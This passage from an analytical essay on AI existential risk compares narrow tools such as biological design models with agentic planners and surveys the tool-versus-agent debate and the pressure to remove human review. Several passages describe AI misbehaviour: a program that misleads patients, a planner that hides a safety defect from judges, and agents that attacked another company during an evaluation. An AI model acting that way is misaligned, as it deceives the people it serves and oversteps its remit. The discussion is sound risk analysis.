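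Wider access is worrying because small risks add up. Suppose that each group able to build some weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. If ten groups can build it, the total risk is about 0.1% per year. If 10,000 groups can, it is 63%:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

This assumes that the newcomers are as dangerous as the original ten. They could be more dangerous, because a cult may fear retaliation less than a government does, or less dangerous, because a cult will have a worse laboratory.

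AI Impacts describes a version of the argument in which AI makes unpopular projects easier to carry out. Large projects have always needed many workers, which hinders any project that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop, such as a plan to destroy humanity. If AI did most of the work, a few people could carry out such a plan. AI Impacts concedes that the argument does not show how strong this effect would be.

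The argument that AI could widen access to weapons by replacing labour is a good one, but it applies poorly to narrow tools. A protein-design program could replace some of the scientists in a secret weapons project, but not its technicians, buyers, managers and guards. Replacing most of the staff would widen access the most, but systems that did this would have to be general and act on their own for long periods, which would make them much more like strategic planners.

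Even if all three premises are true, a catastrophe still requires somebody to use the technology or lose control of it. AI Impacts also lists this objection. Nuclear weapons are an example, since nine countries have them but none has used one in war since 1945.

### When people supply the planning

Carlsmith's analysis focuses on AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, but people already have the last two. A government can plan years ahead, understands how power is useful, and knows who might try to stop it. If a tool gives it superhuman ability in one important field, the government and the tool together have all three properties that make a strategic planner dangerous.

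For example, an intelligence agency might have a program that finds security flaws in almost any software but does not represent what a power station is for. The agency's staff would choose the targets and decide when to strike, how to hide the operation and how to turn each success into money or influence. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, was a similar case on a small scale. The worm was sophisticated, but people chose the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years preparing the attack.

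An agency that gained permanent control of the world in this way would disempower almost everyone, as a misaligned AI system might, but the rulers would be human. This could happen before a strategic planner existed, because it requires less advanced technology. It depends more on people, though, since someone has to want the result and organise it.

One objection is that the agency and its program together form a strategic planner. Carlsmith allows a system to consist of many smaller systems, and excluding human parts may seem arbitrary. If the objection is right, his argument already covers human-directed catastrophe.

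The objection that people with a narrow tool together form a strategic planner stretches the definition too far. An army with rifles also plans, understands power and can defeat unarmed people, so it would count too, and the category would no longer single out anything about AI. It is more useful to ask whether a group of people with a tool calls for different precautions from an AI system that plans for itself. The usual reply to the objection is that it does, for reasons of prevention, detection and scale.

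The argument that misuse by the agency and misaligned AI need different prevention is convincing. Police can arrest the agency's staff, other governments can threaten to retaliate, and the developer can refuse to supply the program. Threats and arrests would not work in the same way on a misaligned AI system, and alignment research would do little about the agency, because the objectives at fault are human.

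People who misuse narrow tools may not be easier to detect than a strategic planner. A group has to communicate, buy equipment and move money, all of which investigators can look for, but a strategic planner would probably have to buy equipment and move money too. One person with a program on a laptop might leave very little trace.

One person can direct only so many systems at once, while a planner could run thousands of copies of itself. This limit on scale is a reason to worry less about people with tools, though it weakens as people automate more of the directing. The reply therefore shows that safeguards against planners will not cover tools, which is important, but not that tools are the greater danger.

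### What has to be true outside the software

A catastrophe involving a narrow tool needs four deployment assumptions, which differ from those for a planner.

| | Narrow tool | Strategic planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the harm** | A malicious or careless operator | The system's own objective |
| **Access** | The operator can get hold of the tool and run it | People let the system act, or it breaks out |
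| **Materials and skills** | The operator finds them outside the software | The system obtains money, equipment and labour for itself |
| **Weak defences** | People cannot contain the weapon or accident that results | People cannot detect the system or shut it down |

A planner might meet some of the conditions itself, for instance by earning money and hiring workers, but a tool needs people to meet all four. Others can intervene at each one. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures from RAND, an American research organisation, that target almost the same points. They would control access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers.

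Turning off a design tool may achieve nothing, because it can produce a dangerous design in an afternoon, and the people who used it can keep the design. A misaligned planner is itself the threat, so deleting every copy in time would solve the problem.

Analysts disagree about how much protection the physical conditions still give. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental testing as remaining barriers to biological misuse, but says they are weakening. *AI and Biorisk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, warns that a narrow focus on AI may distract from existing gaps in biosecurity. For example, if an attacker could obtain dangerous materials without AI, a safer AI model would not close that gap.

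### Biological AI models

Biology is the main test case because viruses copy themselves and spread, so a single release could in principle reach almost everyone. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguishes two kinds of AI that might increase this danger. Large language models learn from text and can explain science to non-experts. Biological design tools, unlike language models, fit the description of a narrow tool. They learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences, and help people design proteins or other biological agents.

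Sandbrink expects language models mainly to increase the number of people who could cause harm with existing methods, and design tools mainly to increase the maximum harm anyone could cause. If both kinds of AI improve, and language models make design tools easier to use, many more people could become able to cause that greater harm.

Sandbrink's worry about how bad a pandemic could get rests partly on the hypothesis that natural pathogens face an evolutionary trade-off between how easily they spread and how deadly they are. If design tools let people get around this trade-off, the worst possible pandemic would be much worse than anything nature is likely to produce, and he thinks it might even pose an existential threat. He considers such an attack improbable, because very few people would want to carry it out and designing the pathogen would take a lot of skill, time and money. Halstead,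 in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, also suggests that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots.

Sandbrink's historical examples show that states may not use the biological weapons they have. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons, probably because it doubted their effectiveness and feared retaliation. Better design tools might remove some of these drawbacks by making such weapons more predictable, but they would not remove the fear of retaliation.

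#### What the models can design

Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative in 2023, when design tools could produce only fairly simple proteins with a single function. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, models trained on proteins or genetic sequences can now predict the effects of mutations and generate proteins, genes and longer stretches of a genome. Much of this work is beneficial. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how variants of the virus would spread and escape immunity, and to develop vaccines and treatments faster.

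The same tool can serve opposite purposes because its users supply its goal. Sandbrink describes an experiment in which researchers showed that a drug-discovery program could design plausible new toxic chemicals when they changed what they asked it for. The program produced only designs on a computer, and turning one into a weapon would take further work.

BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports that researchers have since used biological models to create 16 new working viruses, several of them more infectious than their natural templates. These were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people. The experiment is good evidence that models can help experts design a complete virus, at least a small and simple one. It is much weaker evidence about human pandemics, because a virus that infects people has to contend with the human immune system and spread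 from person to person. The researchers also had the skills and equipment to test which designs worked.

There is little sign that biological AI tools have improved suddenly since then. In its spring 2026 review of the field, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described their progress as steady and incremental.

#### Where the 23% figure comes from

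Writers on this subject often repeat that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high misuse potential. The figure comes from the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, a 2025 study by Webster and colleagues that RAND carried out with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

In the presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) describes how researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They chose 57 of the most advanced tools for closer assessment and gave each a combined score for its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 (about 23%) received a red rating, which indicates high concern, and another 15 received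 an amber rating, which calls for individual follow-up.

The 13 red tools make up 23% of the tools that the researchers assessed in detail and about 1% of all 1,131. Neither percentage shows what share of all biological AI tools is dangerous, because the researchers did not assess the rest as closely. A red rating is a judgement about which tools need attention first, not the probability that someone could use the tool to make a weapon. The score also includes availability, so two tools with the same abilities can receive different ratings.

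Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. This is understandable, because a public list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them.

The study is most informative about access. Zakaria says that over 60% of the red tools are open source, which means at least 8 of the 13. She adds that developers cannot recall a tool after releasing it, and that many tools need only modest computing power. Developers are also spread around the world. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a slightly different count of 1,107 tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023–2024 as in the previous four years combined. An attacker would therefore have little trouble getting most of the red tools. The likelihood of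 a catastrophe depends much more on motives, physical resources and defences.

#### A trial with beginners

Sandbrink asked for studies of uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest randomised trial of this kind so far. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and to language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

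Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that the models helped or hurt. But the trial is also poor evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

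The other results suggest that the models helped a little. More people in the language model group reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This fits Sandbrink's expectation that AI assistants would help little with skills that depend on muscle memory, though he thought they could pass on undocumented tips that people can put into words.

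The trial is indirect evidence about narrow tools. Chatbots are general systems, and Hong and colleagues tested whether they helped beginners repeat something that experts already know how to do. Design tools matter mostly because they might help experts do something new, and a person who cannot carry out a known procedure has little use for a better design. Sandbrink's worry about the ceiling would therefore be just as strong even if the trial had found no uplift. Researchers could get direct evidence by giving experienced scientists a harmless design problem and comparing those who had a specialised tool with those who did not.

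The trial provides more information about the need for materials and skills beyond the software. Most participants failed even though the researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But the participants worked alone, whereas a serious group would try to recruit experts, and the language models they used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk, or of what people could do with additional tools built around the models.

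Developers are already combining the two kinds of AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, reports in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents can select and run some biological tools, and warns that the combination may have abilities that are not apparent when testers evaluate either part alone. A design tool's difficult interface gives some protection against beginners, but much less if an agent can operate the tool for them. Zakaria likewise says that technical complexity is not the same as safety. A trial of chatbots and an index of design tools could therefore both be accurate and still miss much of the danger.

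### Accidents and nuclear early warning

A narrow tool could contribute to a catastrophe without anyone intending it. In one version of AI Impacts' argument, AI leads to more powerful technologies, which lead to worse accidents. For example, a laboratory might use a design tool to study how viruses evade immunity and then accidentally let one of its viruses escape. Careless people are much more common than people who want to end the world, but in an accident no one is trying to maximize the harm or defeat the response.

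Military use raises a similar problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* includes automated systems that miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence among its routes to war. The simplest example is an early-warning classifier that examines satellite and radar data and reports whether missiles are on their way. It would be a narrow tool, but its mistakes could be disastrous because leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to respond.

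Even a very accurate classifier would mostly raise false alarms, since real attacks are rare. Suppose it assesses the data once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in every million assessments. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so it would raise a false alarm about every two years. If a real attack came once a century, about 98% of the classifier's alarms would be false.

The effect of AI on nuclear early warning depends on how people use it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A better classifier might have prevented the alarm, so AI could make early warning safer. But it would make early warning more dangerous if officers came to trust the classifier so much that they stopped checking, or if governments used its speed as a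 reason to shorten the time for decisions. Someone could also cause a false alarm on purpose. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, The Sociable's account of a 2025 RAND study, describes a route to nuclear war in which AI deceives decision-makers with manipulated technical data or signals.

### Would the harm be permanent?

Probably the most important objection to treating narrow tools as an existential risk is that humanity might recover from the disasters they could cause. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors who rebuilt. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns that a sophisticated attacker with biological AI tools could cause an event as damaging as COVID-19 "or potentially much worse", but COVID-19 did not come close to ending humanity, so even a much worse event might be recoverable.

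RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines whether AI could kill every human being, leaving aside lesser catastrophes and whether AI would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

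| Case | Main obstacle to extinction | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and too widely spread | The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would survive | They could not tell whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out |
| Deliberate global heating | Someone would have to make huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases without being stopped | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

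In the first two cases, the difficulty would be killing everyone. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. He thinks some combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but an attacker would then have to find and kill people who had isolated themselves. He says that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors, despite the fallout and nuclear winter.

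#### What an attacker would need

The RAND team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

A narrow tool would normally meet none of these requirements. People would have to meet them instead, and some are harder to meet than others. Some people may well want to destroy humanity, and people can lie and gain control of factories. The last requirement is the main obstacle. An AI system might conceivably run on automated power stations and repair itself with robots. A human group would have to keep hunting for survivors after the collapse of the society that supplied its food, fuel and spare parts, and would finally have to kill its own members.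 Human-directed extinction therefore looks even harder to achieve than the scenario Vermeer describes, unless the group's weapon reached everyone without further effort.

Vermeer also says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. If he is right, a laboratory leak or a false alarm might cause a global disaster but would be very unlikely to kill everyone directly. His team considered three scenarios, however, and a pathogen or technology outside them could behave differently.

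#### Catastrophes short of extinction

The RAND team's conclusions are less reassuring if several disasters happen together. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, the researchers say that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. They add that even if enough people survived to rebuild, the risk of extinction could be high because a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* describes a similar role for conflict that AI makes worse. Such conflict may not cause an existential catastrophe directly, but it could damage trust and cooperation and leave people less able to deal with other threats. A pandemic or nuclear war could therefore add to existential risk even if people could recover from it alone.

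Extinction is also only one kind of existential catastrophe. In June 2025, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, replied to the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It mainly objects that those who take power seldom need to kill everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' 9 million people, and the country surrendered. An AI system that gained control of the world by such means could later kill everyone if it had reason to.

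The reply is right that the RAND team set a higher bar than the definition of existential catastrophe requires. The reply focuses on strategic planners, but its point also applies to a government that uses narrow tools to break into its rivals' computers, watch its opponents and disable their weapons. Such a government could disempower most of humanity without using an engineered pathogen.

The Dutch example is less helpful on permanence, because the occupation ended after five years, when foreign armies defeated Germany. A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign armies to fear, but its leaders would still grow old, fall out with each other and have to trust their successors, which is how many dictatorships have weakened or ended. Narrow tools could help them spot disloyalty, but a permanent regime would need something that kept enforcing its rules after the people who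 made them had died. A system able to do that without human direction would probably be a strategic planner.

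## Whether competition turns tools into agents

A company with a program that gives excellent advice can save time and wages by letting the program act on its own advice. If the savings are large, competitors who keep people in charge of every decision may lose business. In 2011, researchers were already arguing about how strong this pressure would be, long before any program was general enough to test it.

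### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky's model of a safe advanced system was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. In an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, he sketched a far more general program that would work in the same way. The exchange appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). Slightly simplified, the program looks like this:

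```
1  score = make_scoring_rule(user_request)
2  best_score = lowest possible value
3  for each action in possible_actions:
4      outcome = predict(action, data)
5      if score(outcome) > best_score:
6          best_score = score(outcome); best_action = action
7  report(best_action)
```

Line 1 turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes, and line 2 sets a starting score that any action will beat. Line 3 loops through the possible actions, and line 4 uses a fixed set of data to predict what each would lead to. Lines 5 and 6 keep the best action found so far. Line 7 shows the user the best action, broken into steps, with predictions for different times and circumstances.

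Suppose the user wants to get to the airport quickly, and the program predicts that three routes will take 40, 25 and 30 minutes. It keeps the first route, replaces it with the second, rejects the third, displays the second and stops.

If a programmer changes `report` to `execute` in line 7, the program drives the car. The other six lines stay the same, so the program is no more intelligent than before, but nobody looks at the plan before it happens. Tallinn pointed out that someone could also leave the tool alone and write a small "master" program around it:

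```
repeat:
    data = observe_world()
    action = ask_tool(goal, data)
    execute(action)
```

His example was a master program that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop was probably trivial, though a program that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person. He was more worried that someone would use the tool to take over the world.

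Karnofsky developed the proposal in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. He argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from what the software does with the result, they can have it display the answer without acting on it. Nearly all existing software allowed this separation, so he thought people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default. He also saw no reason to expect such a tool to deceive its users, since it would not be trying to achieve anything.

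### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, thought the proposal sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he listed four abilities that the program would need and that nobody knew how to build: understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, finding a good plan without trying every action, and explaining the plan.

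A program can't try every possible action in a complicated task. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10<sup>20</sup> versions, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. A real program would have to search selectively, so its answer would depend on which plans its search tended to find as well as on the scoring rule.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step required abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. Developers might build it by copying how the human brain makes predictions and running the copy on faster hardware. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 30 years to produce a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves, and they had to study the structure of the puzzle and invent new methods. A tool that could match them would need to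 do original research and write its own code. Much of the system's intelligence would then be inside the prediction step, which looks like a simple request for a forecast. Tallinn was also most worried about this step, and asked what would stop a tool from causing harmful side effects while it worked on a very hard question.

#### What the user sees

The last line also involves hidden difficulties. If a chess computer recommends a move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The user could insist on plans that people can understand, but the program would then have to choose explanations for their effect on the user's mind.

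Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it answers that he will certainly die soon. The program has predicted that he will believe the answer and take his own life, which makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that the program should display its plan using a fixed method that had no goal of its own. People would question the program about the plan's effects, adjust it until the plans looked safe, and carry them out by other means. They could automate more once the program had proved reliable. Yudkowsky objected that even listing a plan's effects requires knowledge of what people care about. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. The program's report might leave out the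 music, and it could not include every effect because the list would be endless.

Karnofsky thought ordinary software had already dealt with this problem. Google Maps does not find routes the way a driver does, but its map makes the route easy to check. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the program that won Netflix's competition to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to work out why it recommended a particular film.

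Whether the tool has a reason to mislead people depends on what it maximises. Here are two possible rules, in which U measures how good the outcome is, a is an action and m is a message:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{user does } a] \qquad\qquad m^{*}=\arg\max_{m}\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{user sees } m]$$

Suppose treatment A cures 90% of the patients who take it and treatment B cures 60%. When doctors describe the treatments honestly, 30% of patients accept A and 90% accept B. A program that considers only what happens if the patient takes the treatment recommends A. A program that also considers whether the patient will agree would favor B among honest recommendations, because recommending A honestly would cure 27% of patients and recommending B honestly would cure 54%. But if 95% of patients would accept A after reading a message that hid its side effects, about 86% would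 be cured, so the second program would mislead them.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) defends the same distinction, arguing that a system can optimise its advice without optimising it to win acceptance. Karnofsky's program follows the left-hand rule, so the patient example is not a fair objection to the program as he wrote it. The music collection is a better objection, because an honest report can still leave out what matters. Drexler also warns that competition may favour systems with perversely appealing messages. A company that trains a chatbot to earn good ratings from its users has already moved some way towards the right-hand rule.

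### What it costs to keep a person involved

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to make suggestions because most software he knew of did. Yudkowsky replied that people mostly notice the software they interact with. A computer moves data around its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the user, because getting human advice takes too much time or effort, or helps too little.

Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, turned this into a general argument about competition. He used Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If people account for a fraction h of the time a job takes, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times as fast. A trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half of its delay can at most double its speed.

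The law also implies that the pressure to remove people grows as AI improves. Suppose a job takes 54 minutes of computing and 6 minutes of human review. Dropping the review saves 10% of the time. If better hardware cuts the computing to 6 minutes, dropping the review saves 50%, even though the reviewer is no slower.

Branwen's best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, people chose among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. People then mostly prepared openings in advance and left the game to the program.

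Chess is an unusually favourable case for automation, since the rules are fixed and a lost game harms nobody. Branwen accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents elsewhere. A slow reviewer can still be worth paying for where mistakes are expensive. A reviewer who costs $100 per job and catches a $1 million mistake in one job out of 1,000 prevents an average loss of $1,000 per job. But the company gains nothing from the review if the harm would fall on other people and no law would make the company liable.

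Human approval can also stop being an effective check even when a person still gives it. Branwen warns that people who mostly follow a program's advice lose the skill to check it, as drivers do with satellite navigation. He adds that navigation programs change the traffic they report on, because so many drivers follow them, and can make congestion worse by sending each driver along what looks like the fastest route. A program that so many drivers follow has much of the influence of an agent, even though each driver is free to ignore it.

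### Do agents also learn better?

Second, Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. His short proof is that an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

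Branwen thinks agents will usually do better than this minimum, because choosing what to learn from is a kind of action. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within one degree. It needs about 100 tests if a researcher fixes the temperatures in advance, but only seven if it chooses each temperature after seeing the last result, because it can then halve the range every time. He cites similar theoretical results, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

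AlphaGo shows the advantage on a larger scale. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in those games. Branwen also discusses systems that choose which parts of an image to examine, how long to compute, or which design to use for a new network. He concedes that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

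This is good evidence that choosing helps learning, but "action" is too broad a category here. A network that selects which words in a sentence to focus on, as modern language models constantly do, is acting in Branwen's sense. Carlsmith also counts plans about a system's own computation as agentic planning. But neither the network nor the melting-point program needs any concept of power over people, so the argument is much stronger for narrow agents than for strategic planners. The proof also compares only performance, so it does not show that the better-performing agent would be worth its risks.

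Karnofsky had already suggested a compromise for collecting data. A tool could recommend what to collect and explain why, and people could let it collect particular kinds of data without their approval once its recommendations had proved sound. This keeps much of the learning advantage but is slower than letting the system collect any data without approval, so a developer in a hurry would still be tempted to automate the approvals.

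### Carlsmith's three reasons to expect planners

Carlsmith cites Branwen but makes the case for planners more cautiously. His main reason is that planning and strategic awareness are useful. Planning is a general way to get results in complicated, unfamiliar situations with few chances for trial and error, such as launching a product or winning a war. Strategic awareness helps a system understand what is going on around it and deal with other agents, including people.

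The second reason is that planners may be the cheapest systems to build with the techniques developers have. Carlsmith compares them to flammable tables. If flammable wood is the cheapest material, table makers have an incentive to use it, even if customers would pay just as much for a table that couldn't burn. Similarly, developers may lack the data to train a separate system for every job. It may be cheaper to train one system that has a broad picture of the world and can learn new jobs from a few examples, even if most of those jobs don't require planning.

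The third reason is that planning and strategic awareness might emerge as by-products of training. For example, a system might work out strategically important facts from information that looked harmless.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful. His doubts about whether planning is needed come largely from cases where it seemed necessary but perhaps wasn't. Besides AlphaStar, he mentions language models that write complex code and squirrels that bury nuts for the winter.

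These doubts count more against the claim that planning will arise by accident than against the claim that companies will build planners on purpose. A customer who wants a product launched cares about the result and may be willing to pay for a system that plans how to achieve it.

### A chief executive made of four modules

Developers who divide a job among systems that do not plan may still end up with a planner. Carlsmith shows why, using the example of a chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. Another generates plans that the first will rate highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems.

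Suppose the company will accept only plans with at least an 80% chance of approval, and the systems produce these figures:

| Plan | Predicted gain in earnings | Predicted chance that judges approve |
|---|---|---|
| Open a second factory | $40 million | 95% |
| Buy a competitor | $70 million | 85% |
| Conceal a safety defect | $90 million | 2% |

The company rules out concealing the defect and chooses the remaining plan with the highest predicted earnings, which is to buy the competitor. The fourth system then assigns the work of valuing the competitor, arranging a loan and negotiating a price.

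None of the four systems has the goal of making the company richer. The earnings predictor, for example, would be just as accurate for a company that wanted to lose money. But together they model the world, search for actions that score well and carry out the best one, as Karnofsky's program does with `execute` in its last line. The combination can also be strategically aware, because forecasting earnings accurately requires predicting what regulators, rivals and employees would do. Carlsmith stresses that its designers deliberately built it to plan.

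The division still lets people read a plan as it passes from one system to the next, and lets real judges replace the system that predicts their verdicts. Carlsmith thinks this could be a useful check. However, a system that searches for highly rated plans will also find plans that the predictors rate too highly. If it found a way to conceal the defect without the judges noticing, their predicted approval might rise from 2% to 90%. The company would then choose that plan, and real judges might miss the problem too.

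The advantages also depend on the company continuing to use them. Carlsmith expects pressure to automate more of the work as people become the slowest part of the system. He adds that a person may make no difference to what the system does if their part of the work doesn't meaningfully constrain it.

### Drexler's alternative

Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services, consists of many specialised systems that perform bounded tasks, including developing new services. If a customer needs something that no existing system can do, the development services build a system that can. The whole collection could therefore become as general as anyone wanted. In his 2018 EA Global talk, Drexler said that agents would be useful products of this technology but not central to it.

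Drexler gives translation as one example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A translator benefits from knowing about law, medicine and politics, but its job is to translate the text. Drexler concludes that developers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge. He has since applied his framework to large language models, which suit it quite well because one model can support many services.

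He also disputes the economic argument for removing people. He thinks competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight adds value to design work. Amdahl's law partly supports him. If a merger takes six months to complete, a day of board review adds less than 1% to the total time. But a trading program that waited a day for approval would be useless. Competition should therefore remove people from fast, frequent decisions before slow, important ones.

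This is a good reply to the claim that competition will force companies to automate everything, but it relies on people recognising which decisions are strategic. An agent that repairs software may have to decide whether to use a password it has found, and a company's board won't discuss that decision. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents decided to attack another company while working on an evaluation, although OpenAI had not asked them to make that decision.

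Drexler's claim that general agents offer no compelling value is weaker still. An investor may want a system that earns money with as little supervision as possible, and services she has to direct herself are a poor substitute. She could connect the services so that they directed each other, but that would recreate Carlsmith's artificial chief executive. Drexler accepts that AI services could help people build dangerous agents and empower bad actors. He also says that the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behaviour need further study.

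### What has happened since

Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that connecting a car to Google Maps so that the program could drive it was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". It was difficult, but companies such as Waymo were interested enough to build self-driving cars.

Developers have also built agents from language models. Early chatbots gave answers that a person had to act on. Developers later added scaffolds that repeatedly prompt a model for its next action and carry it out, much like Tallinn's master program. The main difference is that a language model usually proposes an action directly, without scoring a list of alternatives as Karnofsky's program does. Karnofsky was right that developers could run such systems as tools, and many people still do, but he underestimated the demand for agents.

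Genewein and colleagues list recent examples of what AI systems can do. One project translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. In another, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs. Groups of agents have also proposed new uses for existing drugs and competed to produce the best hypotheses. These are selected successes, so they show that agents can do valuable work but not how much of the economy uses them or how often people check their work.

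Falling computing costs should strengthen the pressure that Branwen described. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that now needs $1,000 of computing and $100 of human review would need only about $16 of computing after three years, and the review would rise from 9% of the total cost to 86%. Genewein and colleagues also expect any tasks that still require people to become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. However, they note that more advanced systems might need much more computing power, especially where attackers and defenders compete, as in cybersecurity. Human review would then remain a smaller part of the cost.

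Specialised scientific models have not disappeared. The recent growth in the number of biological AI tools is only a rough guide to how much people use them, but developers would probably not have released so many if general models had made them pointless. An agent does not need to learn to predict a protein's structure if it can run a program that already does it well.

This outcome fits parts of both Drexler's and Branwen's accounts. Specialised systems remain useful, as Drexler expected, and companies want general agents that can decide when to use them, as Branwen expected. Competition has so far changed general models far more than narrow tools. A protein model does not have to become more agentic when an agent operates it, but a person may no longer choose the model's next task.

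## General systems designed to have no goals of their own

The division into strategic planners and narrow tools leaves out systems that know as much as a planner, including how people gain and keep power, but use this knowledge only to answer questions.

Omitting general systems without goals of their own matters because much of what people want from advanced AI, such as finding the cause of a disease or predicting the effects of a law, seems to require broad knowledge more than goals. If developers could build a system that supplied only the knowledge, they would not have to choose between the dangers of planners and the limits of narrow tools.

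### The Scientist AI proposal

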